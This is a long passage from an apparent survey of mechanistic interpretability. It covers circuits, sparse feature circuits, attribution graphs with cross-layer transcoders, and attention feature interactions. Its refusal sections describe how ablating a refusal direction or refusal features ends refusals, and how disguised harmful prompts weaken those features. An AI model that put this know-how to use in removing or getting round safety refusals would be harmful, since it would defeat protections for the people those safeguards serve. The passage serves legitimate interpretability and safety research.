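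Patching a head alters everything that depends on it, so a large effect does not show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these direct and indirect effects. They passed the head's patched activation only to chosen receivers, such as the output or one other head, while the other heads in between kept their original values.

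Working backwards from the output, they first found "name mover" heads, which attend to Mary from the last token and copy her name. They then patched the paths leading into these heads and found a second group that steers the name movers' attention away from John. This second group relies on earlier heads that detect that John's name has already appeared. Together the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one left over.

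The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' activations with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But when they removed all the name movers from the complete model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. They also searched for removals that affected the circuit and the complete model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart (87% of the original). So the circuit reproduces the behaviour in ordinary conditions but does not always predict what happens when parts are missing.

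The circuit did predict an error. If the model picks the name that has not been repeated, an extra sentence that repeats Mary's name should make it choose the wrong name more often. With such a sentence, the model wrongly preferred John 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name. A list of features containing "Mary" and "John" would give no reason to expect this, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this error without the circuit.

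### Circuits made of features

A circuit of attention heads shows where information goes, but often not what the information is. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE features as nodes instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They also added error nodes for the part of each activation that an SAE left out, so that the circuit could include computation the SAEs had missed.

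One pair of prompts was "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output measure, m, was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a feature is the change in m when its strength on the first prompt, a₁, is replaced by its strength on the second, a₂. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects:

estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a₂ − a₁)

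The gradient, ∂m/∂a, is the rate at which m changes as the feature gets stronger. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features at once. With invented numbers:

| Feature | a₁ | a₂ | ∂m/∂a | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Plural subject | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| School | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |

"School" is the most active feature on both prompts, but it drops out because it does not differ between them.

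The estimate can be wrong when the response is not a straight line. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1) and a rises from 0 to 3. The true change is 2, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Marks and colleagues reduced such errors by averaging the gradients at ten points between the two values. In this example, seven of the ten gradients are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

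Edges work in a similar way. The estimated effect of an upstream feature u through a downstream feature d is

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u₂ − u₁)

If each unit of u raises d by 0.4 and each unit of d raises m by 0.5, a rise of 2 in u gives the edge a score of 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. For edges between distant parts, the researchers subtract the effect that passes through nodes between them. They then discard nodes and edges with small scores.

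Each node's score still measures only that node's individual effect, so two features that can replace each other may both score close to zero and drop out of the circuit.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. In the feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is biased towards features, because a single error node can hold a whole vector of unexplained activity, while a neuron holds only one number. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes the claim that circuits of neurons need to be so much larger.

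Circuits small enough to read can leave out much of what produces a model's behaviour. For phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues labelled an 86-node circuit. Some of its features detect whether "athlete" is singular and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the inserted clause and move the number information to that position. The circuit recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance, although the account is sensible.

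The researchers also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it partly learned to detect gender. The circuit behind its decisions had 67 features. When the researchers removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. This used only the circuit's nodes, so a list of features ranked by causal effect would have been enough.

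### What lies upstream of refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in many open chat models. Removing it stops the models from refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. The finding does not explain how the words of a request activate this direction.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for earlier features that feed into refusal in Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2b. They wrote three harmless requests that came close to triggering a refusal, about hugging a person, running a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium and getting a client to pay for a service. They used gradients to find the layer 5 features that would most increase the refusal direction at layer 15, then added these features one at a time while the model read the prompt.

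The model had answered all three requests, but with a feature added it refused them and gave reasons that matched the feature. With an "infectious disease" feature, it declined to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen". With a "scam" feature, it treated the payment question as a request to defraud someone. For the hugging request, the strongest candidate was a feature for sexual content, while features for greetings and social gestures had the opposite effect.

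The results come from three hand-picked prompts, and Lee and colleagues chose layer 5 arbitrarily. Like other steering results, theirs show what can cause a refusal but don't establish what usually causes one.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined real refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they identified features that affected refusal. They used the term "refusal features" for those that mattered in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and "harm features" for those that mattered only in some.

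Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This supports a path from harm features to refusal features. Templeton and colleagues' attribution result in Claude 3 Sonnet had not traced a path of this kind.

Yeo and colleagues then took harmful requests that the models had refused when worded plainly but answered when disguised, and compared feature activity on the two versions. The refusal features were 73% weaker on the disguised versions in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. The harm features were 49% weaker in Gemma but only 10% weaker in Llama. Llama therefore answered some requests while its harm features were nearly as active as when it refused, so a list of active features that includes "harm" would be a poor guide to whether the model would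 answer.

The researchers also trained classifiers on plainly worded requests and tested them on disguised harmful ones that the models had answered. They labelled these test requests harmless, because the models had treated them that way. For Llama, a classifier using only the refusal features scored 66%, and one using the full activations scored 3%. The second classifier had therefore marked 97% of the requests as harmful, which is what a safety monitor should do. The test shows that refusal features track the model's behaviour better, not that they detect danger better.

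Refusal also has backup features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, gave the chat versions of the same two models 861 harmful prompts and looked for sets of features whose removal ended the refusal. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features they found were inactive on prompts where those features seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, Llama stopped refusing on 372 prompts, compared with about 600 when they removed the inactive ones too. This is probably because dormant features switch on once others are removed, much like the backup heads in GPT-2. A list of the features active on the original prompt would miss these dormant features.

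As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed equal numbers of random active features. This ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma.

Prakash and colleagues also fitted a formula with pairwise products, similar to the one behind SAR₂, to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Features chosen with its help ended refusal far more often than features chosen by a linear classifier, which ended it on only 101 prompts. They took this as evidence of nonlinear interaction. The evidence is weak, because the two selection methods differed in other ways and the formula captures which features occur together on harmful prompts, not the effect of removing them together.

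*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a much simpler case. Several features made up the refusal direction in the model it examined, but only one accounted for the causal effect, and that feature produced the reply's opening word, "As". Such a feature may control how a refusal begins without being involved in the decision to refuse.

Studies of larger components also differ on how concentrated refusal is. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), the model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts, and removing the refusal direction cut this to 6.3%. Restoring the normal values of 3,000 connections, about 1% of the total, raised it to 95.3%. Removing these connections from the normal model lowered refusal to 20.3%, while removing random sets of connections had little effect on a related measure. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer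 Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that 28–48% of upstream components were needed to reproduce most or all of the effect of steering refusal. Connections and components are different units, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Studies agree more closely that different kinds of refusal share parts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) built circuits for five categories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each containing the top fifth of the eligible MLP output channels. The circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.571, compared with about 0.11 for two randomly chosen sets of the same size. This fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that some features matter for every category.

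All these circuits and feature sets either describe refusal over many prompts or come from tests of a few features on one prompt. An attribution graph traces the connections between features on a single prompt. The table compares attribution graphs with the other kinds of graph.

| | Association graph | Component circuit | Feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | SAE features | Attention heads or MLP layers | SAE features and error nodes | Active transcoder features, error nodes, input tokens and output logits |
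| Edges | Co-occurrence or similar direction | Effect of one component on another along a chosen path | Estimated effect of one node on the output through another | Direct linear contribution of one node to another |
| Scope | A corpus, or the dictionary alone | Usually a task | Usually a task, averaged over prompts | One prompt |
| Causal content | None without further tests | Measured by patching, or estimated from gradients | Estimated from gradients, then checked by ablation | Exact within a simplified copy of the model, but needs checking in the original |
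| Held fixed | Nothing, since there is no intervention | Other heads, while testing a direct path | Gradients, at values taken from the prompts | Attention patterns and normalisation factors |

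## How an attribution graph is built for a single prompt

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt combined to produce the next token. Ameisen and colleagues compute the graph from a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on that prompt. They use a copy because each MLP layer in the original model mixes thousands of neurons through nonlinear functions, so the graph cannot be computed directly from it. Their method extends the one in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which used a separate transcoder for each layer.

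In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answers "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer. Finding "Texas" on a list of active features would not settle this, because the word "Dallas" might activate a Texas feature that has no effect on the answer.

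### Replacing the MLP layers

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has its own set of features at every layer. A feature reads the residual stream x at its layer and computes its strength:

a = JumpReLU(e · x)

Here e is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it responds to. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The feature contributes to the predicted output of the MLP at its own layer and every later layer, with a different decoder vector d for each. The predicted output of the fifth MLP is therefore a sum of contributions from features in the first five layers.

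Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, added up over all layers. It also minimises a penalty that keeps most features inactive. For each feature the penalty is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

where c is a constant and ‖d‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors laid end to end. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

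Next, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the CLT, which gives the replacement model. The only nonlinear step in the CLT is each feature's threshold.

The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular prompt reliably. Its most likely token matched the original model's in only about half of the test cases, partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up.

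### Matching the original on one prompt

To remove these errors, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's prediction, and add it back as a fixed vector called an error node. There is one error node for each token position and layer, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values recorded on the prompt. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much a head reads from each token. Computing these weights is nonlinear, but once they are fixed, the copying is linear. If a head at the last token gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6, doubling a feature at "Dallas" doubles what the head copies from that feature. Normalisation divides the residual stream before each layer by a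 measure of its overall size, which depends on every feature. Freezing the divisor removes that dependence.

The result is a local replacement model, whose activations and output exactly match the original model's on this prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Even a useless CLT whose features never became active would produce a match, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Similarly, the local model and the original may respond differently if someone changes a feature.

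### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, active features, error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two tokens has two nodes. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so an explanation traced back to an error node stops there.

The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength and w is the weight of all the linear paths from s to t. In full,

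w(s→t) = Σₘ (dₛ,ₘ)ᵀ Jₘ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers m that s writes to before t reads the stream. The vector dₛ,ₘ is what s writes at layer m, and eₜ is the direction t responds to. The matrix Jₘ adds up every route from where s writes at layer m to where t reads that does not pass through another feature. At each layer on a route, the information either stays at its token unchanged or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by its attention weight and fixed copying matrix.

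Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 4, and two heads carry it to the last token, where it feeds into a "Texas" feature. The heads' attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. After multiplication by either head's copying matrix, the Dallas vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction that the Texas feature responds to. The two paths contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so w is 0.5 and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

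A target's incoming edges add up exactly to its input before the threshold, but they are exact only for the local replacement model. The edges in the sparse feature circuits described earlier were estimates, because the gradients passed through the model's nonlinear parts.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer* how to compute the edges efficiently. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, provided the pass treats the frozen parts and earlier MLP outputs as constants. The number of passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

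### The Texas step as a path

The following graph uses invented weights for the Dallas prompt. "Say a capital" and "say Austin" stand for features that push the model towards those outputs. The last column gives each edge's weight divided by the total input to its target.

| From | To | Strength × weight | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
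| Error node | Texas | fixed | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Capital | Say a capital | 3 × 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Texas | Say Austin | 2.5 × 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Say a capital | Say Austin | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Dallas | Say Austin | 4 × 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Say Austin | "Austin" logit | 4 × 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Texas | "Austin" logit | 2.5 × 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Say a capital | "Austin" logit | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
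| Dallas | "Austin" logit | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

An edge covers only direct effects. To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix S and add up its powers:

B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

S contains paths of one step, S² paths of two steps, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Dallas reaches the "Austin" logit by four paths:

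- directly: 0.08
- through "say Austin": 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075
- through Texas: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- through Texas and then "say Austin": 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The total is 0.555, of which 0.40 (72%) passes through Texas. The model in this example mostly works out the state first, but it also uses a weaker shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Now suppose that the two weights leading out of Texas were zero, and that Dallas had stronger direct edges to make up for them (2.5 to "say Austin" and 1.4 to the logit). Every feature and the "Austin" logit would have the same strength as before, so a feature list would be identical in both cases. But Texas would have an influence of 0.5 in the first graph and zero in the second, so removing it would change the logit only in the first.

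When a graph includes several possible next tokens, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities. It takes the absolute value of each edge before computing the shares, so a feature that strongly suppresses "Austin" can have as much influence as one that promotes it. Because influence measures only importance, readers need the signs of the original edges to see whether one node promotes or suppresses another.

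The shares can also hide an interaction. If every feature stays above its threshold, removing Texas lowers the "Austin" logit from 5 to 2.5. But suppose "say Austin" has a threshold of 3. Its input is 4 in the full graph, 2 without Texas and 2.5 without "say a capital", so it is active only when both are present. Removing Texas then switches it off, and the logit falls to 1. The edges are the same in both cases because they measure how much each source contributed, not how close the target was to its threshold. An attribution graph can therefore show where two features meet without showing whether both were necessary. Removing each one separately and then both together, as in the SAR experiments, would show this.

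### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, which is far too large to read, so the next step is to prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the most influential ones until they account for 80% of the total. They then recompute the influence and prune the edges in the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 70% left 27 nodes, 80% left 55, and 95% left 236.

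Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary, and pruning can remove features that are necessary for the model's output. In the table above, six nodes feed into the logit directly or indirectly. Pruning them at 80% would keep "say Austin", Dallas and Texas but remove both capital features, even though "say Austin" could not reach a threshold of 3 without them. Such a small graph exaggerates the problem, but it can also occur in larger graphs, because nodes are ranked by their share of the influence and a feature with a modest share may still be necessary.

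Many of the remaining nodes have nearly the same role. In the prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three fed the same later features. Because only the initial D mattered for the acronym, the researchers merged the three features into one supernode. Depending on the question, they group features by the texts that activate them, by their effects on the output or by their connections. An edge between supernodes is a weighted average of the connections between their members. Target features that receive most of their input from outside their own group get more weight.

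Researchers make these groups by hand, which takes time and requires judgement. Some of a persuasive diagram's clarity may come from how the features were grouped. Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues reduced this risk by settling their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no single method could produce all the kinds of group they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses additional prompts to group features and typically produces 30 to 50 named supernodes per circuit.

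### What happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The real Dallas graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", joined by another from "capital" to "say a capital". It also contained a shortcut from Dallas that bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model used two-step and shortcut reasoning in parallel.

The researchers then tested the paths in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing the capital features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. The model's answers also changed as the paths would suggest. It named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and words that were not capitals when they suppressed "say a capital".

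The researchers tested the Texas step most directly by replacing it. They changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and identified a set of California features. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

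Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues had also pushed features to negative multiples of their normal strength. As with other steering results, such large changes show that the state features can control the answer, but not how much of the normal computation passes through them. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need large changes because the features only partly capture each mechanism.

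### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the MLP at their own layer. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison on the 18-layer model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

Some of the extra steps are repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph reduced this path to features in layer 1. Such chains may arise because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer in many models, so the model has to keep amplifying earlier information to stop newer information from obscuring it. A single CLT feature can represent all this amplification, which also reduces the risk that a missing feature breaks the chain and prevents a researcher from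 tracing it further back.

But a CLT can also leave out real steps. In the PLT graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

The training penalty makes this kind of error more likely. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, ‖d‖ is 1. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a later layer, ‖d‖ rises to √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature at the later layer would bring the total to 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when the CLT uses an early feature to predict the later layer's output directly, even if the original model computed that output from an intermediate result.

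*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit, which computes a logical rule in several steps. The CLT reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step paths. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, in which CLTs and PLTs sometimes suggested very different circuits for the same behaviour.

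This matters when the question is whether a model reasoned in steps or took a shortcut. A short path in a CLT graph is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the CLT may have created the path. An intermediate step in the graph, such as Texas, is more credible because the training penalty works against it, but it still has to be tested with interventions.

In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compared CLTs and PLTs by replacement score, a common measure of how much of the output traces back to the prompt through features rather than errors. CLTs generally scored higher, even with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse. A CLT that skips a step can still score well, so the result does not show which graph is more faithful. The interpretability company Goodfire used a CLT to study how GPT-2 judges whether one number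 is greater than another. Its researchers recovered much of the structure known from earlier work, but also found hints that sparse replacement models divide up the mechanism differently.

### Open tools and what they cost

Anyone can now produce an attribution graph for a small model with circuit-tracer, a library released by Anthropic and developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Given a prompt, the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and runs interventions. Using it with Gemma-2 2B requires a graphics processor (GPU) with about 15 GB of memory, which free online services provide, and larger models need up to 40 GB. The website Neuronpedia lets users run the library without installing it, and they had created more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report.

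At first the library supported only Gemma-2 2B and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. By November 2025 Hanna and colleagues had extended it to models of up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, also lists PLTs for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. These transcoders are already trained, so users can skip the step that takes the most compute.

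A CLT is large because each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. If each feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, the CLT has about 20 billion parameters, well over ten times as many as the model it explains. PLTs with the same number of features would have about 4 billion.

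Draye and colleagues trained their CLTs on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. They also had to store the model's activations, which they compressed from about 20 terabytes to 4. The CLTs explained roughly 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which leaves a substantial part in the error nodes.

The compute needed to train a CLT rises quickly with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 H100-hours, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844. Others can then use the trained CLT on any number of prompts, but they have to redo the labelling and grouping for each new graph.

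### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

Error nodes are a common obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the CLT's training text, which probably made the reconstruction worse. This is a problem for safety work, because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

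The graph also omits inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know why these features are inactive, but a standard graph does not contain them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but it is much harder to find one among millions without knowing which to look for.

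A graph for a single prompt also records only one calculation. As Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors point out, it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may reproduce the right answers while breaking up the structure that produced them. Connections that hold across all prompts can give a more general picture, but they have other problems.

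Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token, only what it copied from that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the same word, "Aunt", came just before it. The researchers also kept attention fixed during their interventions, so those tests could not detect effects that work by changing where a head attends.

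A graph that leaves out attention can miss the whole explanation for a multiple-choice answer. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified B as correct. Further tests found that "correct answer" features were crucial, probably because they directed attention to the right option. Some newer graphs include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a version for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, with the Dallas prompt as the example. Its attention nodes list the pairs of features that contributed most to which token a head attended to.

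## How pairs of features decide where a model attends

Attribution graphs that freeze attention leave out how a head determines which token to read from. The attending token supplies a vector called the query, and each token it could read from supplies a vector called the key. The head scores each of those tokens by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key. Both vectors carry many features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, and a feature list doesn't show these pairs.

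Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Attention* that the main unsolved problem in understanding attention was why models attend where they do.

### Writing the score as a sum over pairs

Let x be the residual stream at the attending token and y the residual stream at a token it might read from. The head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get the query and y by a matrix W_K to get the key. The score is their dot product:

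score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀWy, where W = W_QᵀW_K

Models also divide the score by a constant, which W can absorb. An SAE rewrites the two activations as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + ε

y = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b + ε′

Here the a's are the features' strengths at the attending token, the c's are their strengths at the other token, b is the SAE's constant vector, and ε and ε′ are the parts it fails to reproduce. Multiplying out the brackets gives

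score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms containing b, ε or ε′

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived the same double sum but dropped the error terms. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) kept the error terms, so their sum equals the full score.

Each term in the double sum is a QK interaction, the product of two feature strengths and a weight. If either feature is absent, the term is zero, so the whole term counts as interaction in the sense used earlier. With 100 active features at each token, the sum has 10,000 terms.

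For a fixed query, however, the score is a weighted sum of the features at the other token. If researchers removed features only at that token, the effects on the score would add up exactly. To find the interaction, they have to change features at both tokens.

A feature can also have a different effect at the attending token than at the token it attends to. "Harm" at the attending token paired with "refusal" at the other generally has a different weight from the reverse. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the weights alone how SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models change the next layer's queries and keys. Features took part in attention most in the middle layers. A feature can help direct attention without matching any recognisable token, so its usual label may not indicate this role.

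Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so a pair's contribution depends on the distance between the tokens. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that, under mild assumptions, these rotations can be moved into the token vectors while each head keeps a single matrix W.

### One pair that raises the score and one that lowers it

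Suppose a model has to choose between option A, which is wrong, and option B, which is right. Two features matter at the attending token, "need an answer" and "refuse", and two at each option, "correct answer" and "harm". With invented numbers, the weights for the four pairs are:

| Attending token | "Correct answer" on the option | "Harm" on the option |
|---|---|---|
| "Need an answer" | +1 | 0 |
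| "Refuse" | 0 | −1 |

"Need an answer" has strength 2. "Correct answer" has strength 0.5 on A and 2 on B, and "harm" has strength 1 on A and 3 on B. To turn scores into attention weights, the head applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If A and B are the only tokens available, the results are:

| | Score of A | Score of B | B's share of attention |
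|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" inactive | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| "Refuse" at strength 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 27% |

"Correct answer" is four times as strong on B as on A in both rows, yet in the second row the head attends mostly to A. "Refuse" lowers B's score by interacting with "harm", which is stronger on B than on A. It does not interact with "correct answer".

The result depends on that difference in strength. If "harm" had strength 3 on both options, the scores would be −5 and −2, and B would again get 95%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The example suggests three ways to move attention back to B: remove "refuse", remove "harm" from B, or raise "harm" on A. Anthropic tried a version of each in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only two worked reliably.

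### Competition between tokens

A pair of features can add a large positive term to a token's attention score without explaining why the head attended to that token, because softmax compares scores across tokens and other tokens may have the same term. Franco and colleagues instead measure each contribution by its effect on the final attention weight. They split the output of each earlier component along directions taken from the head's own weights, estimate how much each piece raises the attention weight, and remove the strongest pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. The method doesn't require an SAE or a replacement model.

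The researchers' circuits for indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2 2B had 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. The earlier version used scores from before the softmax and also chose components and directions separately, so the softmax accounts for only part of the reduction. Small circuits can still be hard to interpret, and by the researchers' statistical test, 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 Small had a meaningful description, but only 31% did in Gemma.

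The method also identified circuits for the indirect-object task that varied with the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues described a single circuit. The circuit depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different information in different groups of prompts, so a diagram of which heads take part can stay much the same even when the reason they attend changes.

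Competition also means that a feature's activity can depend on something being absent. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small that became active when "com" appeared somewhere after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appeared, it drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. The feature's strongest examples were all web addresses, so someone reading them could easily miss this exception. Distractors of this kind appeared in 5–25% of the texts that contained such a pair of features. Adding distractor words to other texts weakened the features, as expected.

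### Adding attention to attribution graphs

Kamath and colleagues use the double sum to extend attribution graphs. For any edge between two tokens, they find which heads carried the information and then expand those heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

The first step is hard in the graphs described earlier because an edge can span many layers. If a model has ten heads per layer and two features are five layers apart, there are 11⁵ (about 160,000) possible routes between them, because at each layer information can pass through any one of the ten heads or bypass them all. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge passes through more than one head in succession.

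The contribution of head h to an edge, which they call its head loading, is

loading = aₛ × aₜ × (vₜᵀO_hV_hvₛ) × attention weight

The source and target features have strengths aₛ and aₜ and directions vₛ and vₜ. The matrices V_h and O_h determine what the head copies. For the heads with the largest loadings, the researchers rank the QK interactions by size.

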